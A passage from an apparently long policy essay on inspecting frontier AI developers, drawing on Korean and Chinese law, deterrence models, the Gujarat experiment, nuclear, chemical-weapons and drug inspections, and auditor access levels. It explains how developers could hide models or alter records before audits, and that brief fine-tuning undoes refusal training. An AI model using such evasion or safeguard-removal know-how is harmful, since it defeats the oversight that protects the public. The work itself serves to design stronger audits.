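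Legislators added Article 40 in committee in a single day, as Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported. Companies objected that one investigation could cripple a start-up. The government promised exceptions, but Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported that industry representatives were still asking for clear criteria. Article 40 remains in the amended text of 20 January 2026 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), and the Act took effect on 22 January.

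On paper a complaint can start an investigation, but the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The ministry makes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, so for now it may investigate only after such harm has occurred. The safety duties also apply only to systems that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.

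### Free judgement in China

China has no single AI statute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the country's AI regulation as a mixture of national plans, technical standards, older laws and rules for particular applications. Those rules include the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023.

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services lets the competent government departments inspect these services in line with their responsibilities. It specifies no trigger, so a provider can't object that the officials lacked grounds for an inspection. The provider must cooperate, explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors the technical and data support they need. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

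The European Commission comes fairly close to this freedom when it evaluates systemic risks, but it has to consult a board and explain its request. Article 19 requires neither, so officials can act on a hunch, which is useful when the evidence is inside the company. They can also leave a well-connected company alone for years, and the article doesn't require them to explain why. The Measures don't apply to models that developers don't offer to the public in mainland China, so this power may not reach the internal models that some experts worry about most.

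### How often is often enough?

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic logic of deterrence in 1968, for crime in general. Applied to an audit, it says that a developer who cares only about money will comply if

p × d × F ≥ g

where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that the audit detects the breach, F is the penalty, and g is what the developer gains from the breach.

Suppose a developer would gain €200 million by skimping on its safeguards and would face a penalty of €900 million, which is 3 percent of its €30 billion worldwide turnover. To deter it, the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit detects the skimping must be at least 200/900, or about 0.22.

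| Chance that an audit detects the breach (d) | Chance of an audit needed to deter it (p) | Audits a year for ten such developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | More than 1, so impossible | – |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 7 or 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 4 or 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 3 |

A regulator with poor access has to audit more often. If better access raises an audit's chance of detecting a breach from 0.3 to 0.8, the regulator needs fewer than half as many audits. If the chance is below 0.22, no number of audits is enough, because the developer would breach the rules even if it knew an audit was coming. The AI Office can't easily make up for poor access by auditing more often, because it may be able to manage only one or two evaluations a year.

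How an audit starts also affects its chance of detecting a breach. Suppose a developer can hide most of its problems if it knows the date, so a yearly audit detects a breach with a probability of 0.2. The audit is certain to happen, so the overall chance of detection is also 0.2, just short of what is needed. An unannounced audit that happens with a probability of 0.4 and detects the breach with a probability of 0.8 gives an overall chance of 0.32, which is more than enough. Surprise helps less if the audit relies mainly on old logs that nobody has altered.

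In South Korea, F is tiny. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, so even an audit that was certain to happen and never missed anything couldn't deter a breach worth more than that through fines alone. A breach of the safety duties also doesn't appear to bring a fine immediately. Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for fines, and the relevant one is disobeying an order to correct the breach. A large developer would worry much more about the order itself and the bad publicity, so F should include everything a company loses when an auditor catches it.

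### Auditing past offenders more often

Winston Harrington's 1988 paper *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* sought to explain why most American polluters seemed to comply most of the time, even though regulators rarely inspected them and seldom fined them. Harrington showed that a regulator could achieve this by sorting firms according to their record. A firm that fails an inspection joins a group that inspectors visit often and punish severely, and it can leave only by passing later inspections.

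The firm then has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine and to get off the list. In a simplified version, if being off the list is worth W, the condition becomes p × d × (F + W) ≥ g. Suppose the regulator audits listed developers with a probability of 0.6 and detects a breach with a probability of 0.3. With the €900 million fine alone, a developer expects to lose €162 million, less than the €200 million it gains by breaching the rules. If getting off the list is worth at least about €211 million, for example through fewer audits and quicker approvals, the developer does better by complying.

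This approach is appealing because it costs the regulator almost nothing. The regulator saves money by rarely visiting firms with good records, but in Harrington's model some of those firms break the rules until an inspector catches them. The approach is much less attractive if the first breach might involve a pathogen than if it pollutes a river that can recover.

### Where deterrence runs out

The formula applies only if someone at the company does the calculation. Ostrel's managers never heard about the filter, so the threat of an audit could have helped only by persuading them to make engineers report such changes.

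The small number of frontier developers creates a different difficulty. A regulator of a thousand factories can tolerate some cheating and can measure how much occurs. With six frontier developers, a single cheat may cause all the harm the regulator is trying to prevent. Even if each developer has a 95 percent chance of complying in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one doesn't comply is about 26 percent.

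The gain from a breach can also be too large for any fine to deter it. If a breach helps a developer reach the market first and that is worth €5 billion, a fine of €900 million won't stop it, however good the auditors are. Raising the fine works only up to what the company can pay. A company that has caused a catastrophe may be bankrupt by the time the regulator fines it, and the payment wouldn't undo the harm.

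For such breaches, the regulator should judge an audit mainly by its chance of finding the breach before it does damage. Suppose a breach carries a 1 percent risk of €100 billion in damage, an expected loss of €1 billion. An audit with a 5 percent chance of finding the breach in time is worth €50 million, probably several times what it costs. By this reasoning, a regulator should audit even a developer that is safely deterred according to the formula.

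### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

The best evidence on a regulator's judgement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. It covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The other plants got the usual inspections, which the regulator assigned at its discretion.

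Doubling the inspections raised compliance only slightly at the plants that received the extra visits. The researchers suspected poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator targets its inspections, and used the experiment to estimate it, so that they could separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of which plants were chosen. They found that the regulator targeted aggressively. Half of the plants got less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. In simulations, the inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

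The threefold figure is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits because it comes from a simulation; the experiment did not remove all the regulator's discretion. Still, both the experiment and the simulation support the conclusion that where inspectors go matters a great deal.

The 2014 working paper version of the study helps to explain why. Using data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimated that extreme polluters bore most of the costs of regulation. The average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with random visits as in the other group. In the deterrence formula, the experiment raised p for many plants whose F was close to zero, and a moderate polluter that knows the regulator punishes only the worst has little reason to fear a visit.

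The result therefore counts against routine audits with no consequences for ordinary breaches, which is roughly what a yearly audit becomes if nobody acts on the report. It doesn't prove that routine audits in general are useless.

### What an AI regulator could target by

The Gujarat regulator did well with poor information. Duflo and colleagues thought that it knew little about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would cut emissions. So an AI regulator's judgement can be useful even without excellent signals.

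An AI regulator would start at a disadvantage, though, because a frontier developer may replace its main model several times between audits. A polluting factory usually has the same boiler the next year, so its past readings are a fair guide. A developer's record is a better guide to how the company is run, for example whether engineers can switch off a safeguard without telling anyone, than to what its newest model can do.

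The most useful signals would probably be complaints from staff and customers, incident reports, and the regulator's own tests of public models. These work best for products already in wide use. For a model that stays inside the company, nearly everything the regulator hears comes from the company or from an employee willing to risk her career. The regulator's tests would also have missed Ostrel's problem, because the filter was off for only one customer.

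With so few companies, the regulator also has less to gain from choosing between them. Suppose one of six developers has a serious breach and the regulator can do only one audit. A random draw would pick the right company one time in six, and a signal that is right half the time would raise that to one in two. But six audits would cover every developer, whereas the Gujarat regulator would have needed 960 to do the same. An AI regulator's judgement is therefore probably more useful for deciding what to examine inside each company, and when to go back, than for deciding which companies to leave out.

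### A minimum for everyone, with extras

The obvious compromise is to audit every frontier developer at least once a year and let the regulator order more audits. The yearly audits cover companies that nobody suspects and give later auditors a baseline. The regulator can use the extra audits where something has changed. American courts would probably also accept this arrangement more readily than one that left every audit to the regulator's discretion.

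Suppose the yearly audit has a 30 percent chance of detecting a given breach. Half the time, the regulator also becomes suspicious and orders an extra audit, which has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one detects the breach is 58 percent. With a fine of €900 million, the yearly audit alone would deter breaches worth up to €270 million, and the combination would deter breaches worth up to €522 million.

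Lawmakers have already drafted similar rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have required regular assessments of the largest developers, plus extra ones when the regulator ordered them. Canada's amended bill would have required an outside assessment of every general-purpose AI system before its first release and allowed audits on suspicion afterwards. Under its rule on changed systems, switching off Ostrel's filter might have counted as creating a new system that needed a fresh assessment, but someone would have had to notice the change.

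Developers will object to the burden. Gomez and colleagues mention "assurance fatigue", in which people who face constant audits stop taking them seriously. That is a good reason to keep the compulsory part narrow. It could cover what every developer has, such as logs, incident reports and rules on who can override a safeguard, and leave most tests of particular models to release dates and extra audits.

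A required minimum number of audits could be a bigger problem for a small regulator than for developers. If the regulator has staff for six audits a year and the law requires six, it has no staff left for discretionary audits, and a suspicious report has to wait. The Gujarat results suggest that giving up discretionary audits to carry out required ones would be a mistake. Parliaments tend to fund the duties they can count, so a law that creates both kinds of audit should reserve money for the discretionary kind. A private auditor could carry out the yearly audit, as in Illinois, but the regulator would then depend on someone the developer hires.

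A clean yearly report may also make it harder to justify an extra audit a month later, because Ostrel's lawyers would cite it to the regulator. The law could state that a favourable report doesn't count against a later order. Canada's requirement of written reasons would suit the opposite case, in which the regulator refuses a request for an audit.

Choosing a few of the extra audits by lottery would be worthwhile, even though random visits did so little in Gujarat. If every extra audit implies suspicion, news of one could damage an innocent company, and the regulator may hesitate to order it. If a few are random, an extra audit need not imply suspicion. Random audits would also test the regulator's judgement, because if auditors keep finding as much in places chosen at random as in places the regulator picked, the signals it uses to pick them are no good. With six companies, that comparison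 would take many years, but the regulator could get an answer much sooner by randomly selecting safeguards, customers and weeks of records instead.

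## How inspection powers have worked in nuclear safety, arms control and drug manufacturing

The Gujarat experiment measured the effects of letting a regulator choose which factories to visit. It offers less guidance on what inspectors notice once inside, or on whether an agency will act on alarming findings. Decades of inspections in nuclear power, arms control and drug manufacturing provide evidence on both. The inspectors often had stronger powers than any AI regulator has in December 2026, and some of the worst failures happened while those powers were in force.

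### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has stationed its own staff at them since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch the operators at work, according to the NRC's background note on the programme.

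US nuclear inspectors' rights come from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70 (reproduced by FindLaw). The company must give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them and, once they have passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". At a power reactor, staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Otherwise, a phone call from the gate could give the control room several minutes' warning.

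Companies have tested what the NRC's rule means by "immediate" access. In correspondence the NRC has published, one company argued that the rules allowed a minor delay while an inspector who came outside normal hours waited for an escort. Another critic objected that the access rule allowed the kind of warrantless search the Supreme Court had struck down in *Barlow's*. The NRC answered that every company with a licence or permit had consented to inspections in advance. No American AI developer holds such a licence, so a regulator couldn't give Ostrel the same answer.

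An inspector with an employee's access to Ostrel's systems could have read the change log on the day the engineer switched the filter off. What happened at a reactor in Ohio suggests she might not have noticed anything wrong.

### What the inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the 80-ton steel cap on the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the reactor could have run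 for another two to 13 months before the lining gave way.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, examined why the NRC had missed the corrosion, which had gone on for at least four years. The resident inspectors had seen plenty of signs. So much acid was collecting in the air coolers that FirstEnergy cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid and rust kept clogging the radiation monitors. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector didn't remember the report, but told GAO he wouldn't have thought the photographs significant at the time.

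His access was excellent, but he didn't know what rust on a vessel head could mean. Others at the NRC might have known, but the information never reached them because inspectors didn't routinely pass on observations they considered unimportant. The inspector who oversaw the plant's 2000 refuelling from the regional office hadn't heard of the NRC's own warnings about boric acid.

The NRC's numerical limit also falsely reassured inspectors. A reactor could lose up to one gallon of coolant a minute from unidentified leaks before the operator had to find the source. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak beside the hole was about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Total unidentified leakage had at least doubled from its historical level, but the inspectors didn't pursue it because it was still well below the limit. An AI regulator that sets a threshold for some dangerous behaviour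 could make the same mistake if it checks only whether a developer is under the threshold, and not whether the measured level has started to change.

The NRC's system for targeting inspections made things worse. It rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", so Davis-Besse got less attention at review meetings while the regional office sent its staff to plants with known problems. This is a weakness of the approach Harrington modelled, in which firms with good records get fewer visits. That approach depends on the record reflecting the firm's actual conduct, and at Davis-Besse it partly reflected what the inspectors had failed to understand.

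### The shutdown order that the NRC didn't issue

The NRC could have found the hole a little earlier. In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the vessel head, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect those tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks.

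The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002), the agency's internal watchdog, reconstructed what followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. In November the staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and on 21 November the draft went to the commissioners. About six days later, a senior manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company, told him about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. By that afternoon FirstEnergy had sent a list in which it offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and have an operator ready to respond to an accident.

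The next day between 12 and 16 staff members met and voted twice. When a manager asked whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people voted for the order. He then asked whether anyone expected a serious accident before 16 February, and nobody did. The agency dropped the order. Nobody kept minutes or an attendance list, and the NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy its written reasons. It also turned out that FirstEnergy had meant only to add the emergency task to someone's other duties, not to reserve an operator for it.

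The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. Meserve (2003), replying as the NRC's chairman, called most of the report unjustified. He pointed out that the inspection was going to happen either way, that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the agency knew about the corrosion when it made the decision. He accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

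Meserve has a point about hindsight. An order would have revealed the hole only six or seven weeks earlier, after years of growth, so the resident inspectors' failure matters more than the delay. But how the agency decided is still worrying. Several staff members told the inspector general that they wouldn't act against a company without absolute proof of a violation, although the law required only that they lack reasonable assurance of safety. Meserve denied that the agency applied this standard. GAO called the result a Catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof before ordering a shutdown but could get it only by inspecting the vessel head, which required a shutdown.

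The staff also tried to estimate the risk. They put the chance of a tube failing and causing a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 18,500 a year, which was above the level the NRC generally accepted. GAO's consultants thought even this estimate was too low, and so uncertain that its value was questionable.

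A senior NRC official told the inspector general that the agency tries to be sure of winning before it takes a case that might go to court. This caution was misplaced, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the NRC that the plant would shut down voluntarily if the staff remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough. The agency had ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep on duty. An agency with so little practice may easily overestimate how hard a company will fight.

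An AI regulator can avoid part of this Catch-22. Engineers can't open a reactor while it is running, but a developer can copy a model and let inspectors test the copy while customers keep using the original. Inspecting a model is therefore much less disruptive than shutting it down, and a regulator should need much weaker evidence to do it. The regulator will still face the NRC's problem when an evaluation suggests a danger without proving it, so it should decide in advance how much proof it needs.

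The NRC is now reducing its inspections. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes that cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, keep the two resident inspectors, and allow remote inspections where documents and interviews are enough. The agency argues that the industry has performed well for 25 years and that some inspections find very little, but an NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find". The NRC will also stop running the mock attacks that test plants' security, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After 2028 the plants will run the exercises themselves while the NRC watches. The industry's long safe record may well justify some of these changes, but the Davis-Besse plant also had a good record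 before corrosion was found under its insulation.

### Three kinds of nuclear safeguards inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Governments can refuse its inspectors entry in a way that an American power company can't. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each of these countries must declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA verify the declaration. A voluntary agreement called the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed in the 1990s, gives the agency more information and lets inspectors visit more places.

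| Inspection | When the IAEA may use it | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | At a frequency agreed for each facility | A week, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material; some visits come without notice |
| Special | When the country's information, including the results of routine inspections, is inadequate | As soon as possible after consulting the government |
| Complementary access (Additional Protocol only) | To check for undeclared material or resolve a question about a declaration | Usually 24 hours, or two hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting |

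The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives the notice periods for complementary access. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the two-hour notice period can be shorter in exceptional circumstances.

Governments wrote the early nuclear inspection rules largely to protect themselves from inspectors. The 1968 version requires the IAEA to keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum that works, and bars inspectors from operating a facility or telling its staff to carry out a particular operation (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). A similar rule would make an AI audit nearly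 worthless, because evaluators learn what a model can do mainly by running it.

The IAEA's special inspection closely resembles the European Commission's power to evaluate a model for compliance. Each authority must first ask for information and find it inadequate, and each makes that judgment itself. The IAEA has been able to carry out special inspections since the early 1970s, so its record is probably the best available guide to how the Commission's power might work in practice.

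### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT and had a full safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been working on several ways to make a nuclear weapon, at both declared and undeclared sites. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, estimates that Iraq might have had a weapon by late 1993. Some of the secret work went on close to buildings that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, and the IAEA never asked for a special inspection of the rest.

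Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, insisted that his inspectors had missed the programme only because they lacked information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. His defence of the inspectors is fair, but it points to a serious flaw in the system, because the country under inspection supplied most of the information. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), by the agency's former head of safeguards Olli Heinonen, explains that finding a secret facility usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA doesn't have. The agency depends on governments, satellite images and published material for leads.

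The AI equivalent of an undeclared site is a model that a developer trains and uses without telling the regulator. An evaluator could examine Ostrel's public model perfectly and learn nothing about a more capable one on the same servers. A large training run uses so much electricity and so many chips that an outsider might detect it, but a modified copy of an existing model leaves no such trace.

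Inspectors did much better in North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement dates from April 1992 (Blix's 1993 report to the UN), and inspections began soon after North Korea submitted its first declaration in May. The inspectors found that samples of plutonium and nuclear waste didn't match, which suggested that North Korea had made plutonium it hadn't declared. The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold the missing waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 Blix called for a special inspection, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

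North Korea refused that too, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's governing board found the country in breach of its agreement, as the IAEA told its members. For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain cameras and seals. By December 1993, according to the IAEA, Blix was warning that such limited access gave no meaningful assurance that even the declared facilities were being used peacefully. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 and postponed the inspection, which never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

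The system worked in the sense that the IAEA detected the lie. But its demand for a special inspection added little beyond a formal refusal, and what happened next depended on what other governments were willing to do. The Commission is in a stronger position because it can punish a refusal and Ostrel can't respond by building a bomb. Ostrel could leave Europe, however, and a regulator that fears this may be tempted to settle for limited monitoring, the equivalent of cameras and seals.

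The IAEA has carried out a special inspection only when the country wanted one. In 1992 Romania's new government invited inspectors to look into secret plutonium work under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In Syria, the agency did not demand a special inspection even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 and inspectors found uranium particles there on their one visit. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation, and if the country refuses, the agency has to escalate or back down. Its board consists of governments with their own alliances and trade to protect, and Heinonen notes that in practice the board can choose whether to report a breach to the Security Council.

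Inspectors routinely use complementary access to check ordinary details. None of the eight countries that Heinonen lists as having broken their safeguards obligations had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. That may be because the protocol deters cheating or helps inspectors find problems early, but countries with something to hide are also less likely to sign it.

### A challenge inspection that no country has requested

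The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides an even stronger power on paper. Any member country can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member country, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out the inspection. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspection otherwise goes ahead by default, which helps limit the role of politics.

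The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the border. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so it can have five days from the first warning. To limit what it can do in that time, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can then watch the exits themselves.

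Inside a site, the convention allows "managed access", which lets the country protect unrelated secrets during the inspection. The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for substances relevant to the convention. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is harmless.

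Several of these ideas would suit an AI audit. Ostrel could let an evaluator choose which weeks of logs to read, and it could run a test on its secret training code and show her only the result. Logging off the computers is less promising, because the evaluator is there to inspect them.

No country requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, despite suspicions about Syria. After Syria joined in 2013, the OPCW spent more than a decade questioning gaps in its declaration, mostly through visits and talks that Syria agreed to. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW was looking at more than a hundred suspected sites, several times the number Syria had declared.

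A country that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have to reveal how its spies know where to look. If the inspectors arrive too late or go to the wrong building, the accused country can present the result as proof of innocence, and it may demand an inspection in return. The convention doesn't let countries refuse these inspections, but the 1998 American law implementing it lets the president refuse any that might threaten national security. A government that sees its AI companies as strategic assets might well protect them from audits in the same way.

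The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. But a threat loses force if everyone can see that carrying it out would be embarrassing. The Commission's power to evaluate models could weaken in a similar way. The longer the Commission waits, the more its first evaluation will look like an accusation, and the more certain it will want to be before it starts. It could avoid this by evaluating a cooperative developer early, on a fairly minor question.

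### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a lot more practice. It inspects factories that make medicines for Americans, many of them in India and China. It has no authority to enter a factory abroad, but it can stop adulterated drugs at the border, and since 2012 American law has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The Commission has similar leverage over an AI developer in California.

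For years the FDA's main problem was that it had too many factories to inspect. GAO calculated in 2007 that the agency was inspecting about 7 percent of foreign drug factories a year, so it would need more than 13 years to visit each one. In 2010 the FDA had no record of ever inspecting 64 percent of them. By 2016 that share had fallen to 33 percent, or almost a thousand factories. The pandemic then halted most inspections, and in 2023 the FDA still did 36 percent fewer inspections at home and abroad than in 2019. GAO attributed this partly to the agency's struggle to keep experienced investigators.

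The visits themselves were also weaker abroad. American factories usually got no warning, while GAO reported in December 2019 that foreign factories could get up to 12 weeks' notice. The FDA gave notice for practical reasons, such as the need for visas and the cost of flying to a factory that might be closed, but its investigators told GAO that this gave companies time to fix problems before the inspection. The FDA also didn't usually send translators, so investigators relied on the factory's own English speakers or a translator the factory had hired, who might shade workers' answers in the company's favor.

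In 2014 the FDA began a trial of inspecting Indian drug factories with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious findings rose by almost 60 percent. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from better investigators or a worse set of factories. The FDA ended the trial in 2015. It later began another in India and China, and in May 2025 it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. The agency said it already found serious problems more than twice as often in foreign factories as in American ones, even though the foreign factories had time to prepare.

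An inspection that finds a serious problem at a major supplier can lead to a shortage. In November 2022 FDA investigators found plastic bags full of shredded and torn quality records at a factory in Gujarat belonging to Intas, an Indian drug maker. Intas stopped production there. The factory had made about half of America's supply of cisplatin, a common cancer drug, and by the spring of 2023 hospitals were rationing it. The FDA had to allow imports of unapproved cisplatin from a Chinese company. If hospitals and banks relied on Ostrel's model, a regulator that found a serious fault in it would face a similar choice and would need to have considered substitutes beforehand.

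### Notice, and how fast evidence disappears

Advance notice weakened inspections most where evidence was easy to destroy. A factory given twelve weeks' notice has plenty of time to shred its records. In Syria, by contrast, inspectors still found uranium at the bombed site after the government had cleared it and put up a new building. A day's notice is often acceptable for a nuclear site because nobody can reliably remove every trace in a day.

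Advance notice is a much bigger problem with software, because Ostrel can swap one version of a model for another in minutes. Even the two hours' notice that the IAEA gives at a site it is already visiting would be too long for a test of how Ostrel's systems are running. An evaluator already inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, would at least not have to announce her arrival.

But software also allows a safeguard that physical plants can't match. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights, and the code changes if anyone alters even one of them. If Ostrel had to send the regulator a hash of every version it put into service and of each day's log, an evaluator arriving in November could check that the model and records she was given were the ones from April. A company could still register false records on the day or leave out a model, as Iraq left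 out its weapons programme, but it would have to plan the deception before an evaluator asked for access.

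## What auditors need to see, and what each level of access reveals

A matching hash confirms that an evaluator has the right model, but what she can find out about it depends on what else the developer lets her see. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite. The main later proposals on auditors' access all draw on this paper.

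### The argument against black-box audits

Black-box tests can prove that a model has faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, so she mostly finds the kinds of failure she already had in mind. If a model misbehaves only when the input contains one particular phrase, she could send it a million sensible questions without noticing.

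She also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If Ostrel's product refuses a question about a pathogen, she can't tell whether the model refused or the filter blocked the question.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, rather than search for them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues point out that people developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models of the time using open models, whose weights anyone can download. Auditors can do the same, but it is easier to work directly with the weights of the model they are auditing.

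The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations in which it didn't. White-box access lets her check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If she finds no difference, that is stronger evidence than any number of conversations, although the methods for looking are still imperfect.

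*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit needs. Such access lets auditors see how the system behaves in practice, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. These points are compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who also want auditors to query the model, but there is a dispute about when black-box access is enough.

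### The ladder of access

| What the auditor gets | What it can tell her | What it can't tell her | Main risk for the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public product | What a customer can get from it today | What the model would do without its safeguards | Very little that customers don't already pose |
| An API, before release | How often the system gives dangerous answers | Whether the model or a filter is refusing | Someone copies the model by querying it on a large scale |
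| An API without safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | Abilities that it doesn't show when asked | A stolen password gives a criminal a dangerous tool |
| Fine-tuning | What the model could do after a little more training | Whether it already had the ability or has just learned it | A harmful version, and the recipe for making it, may leak |
| Reasoning text | How the model seems to have reached an answer | Anything that affected the answer but isn't in the text | Competitors could train on it |
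| Weights and activations | What the model represents internally | How the company uses the model | Theft of the model |
| Training data and code | What the model could have learned, and how | What it actually retained | Loss of trade secrets |
| Internal documents | What the company knew and decided | Whether staff did what the documents say | Legal liability and embarrassment |
| Logs and staff | What happened | What nobody recorded or will talk about | Exposure of customers' data and security details |
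| Internally deployed models | What the company's most capable systems do | Anything about a model that the company hides | Early disclosure of future products |

A regulator can test the public product without asking anyone, but it may struggle to send enough requests to catch rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts, an auditor who sends 200 requests has about an 18 percent chance of seeing one. She needs about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance. Companies limit how many requests a customer can make, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that those limits can prevent statistically meaningful results.

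An API with generous limits lets an auditor run enough queries to see rare answers. Log-probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each next piece of text is, let the auditor estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Developers have a reason to be careful about sharing these figures, because they can also help someone work out the model's size and design.

If an auditor can switch off safeguards such as Ostrel's filter, she can test what the model can do without them and then measure how much of that they stop. Some developers also have a "helpful-only" version, which they never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing this version best shows what the model could do in the worst case, but a malicious evaluator could also use it to plan a cyberattack.

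Fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on only a few examples can undo much of its training to refuse. Auditors who can fine-tune the model can therefore see roughly what a thief could get from stolen weights, or a customer from a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. The full text of that reasoning can help an auditor tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it refused. The text is less helpful if it leaves out what determined the answer.

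Knowing what is in the training data helps the auditor decide what to test. She can learn a little from a list of excluded topics, more from an estimate of how much dangerous material got past the company's filters, and most from searching the data herself. Access to the developer's code mainly saves time. The settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months to get right, so an auditor who has to start from scratch may use up her whole visit on them.

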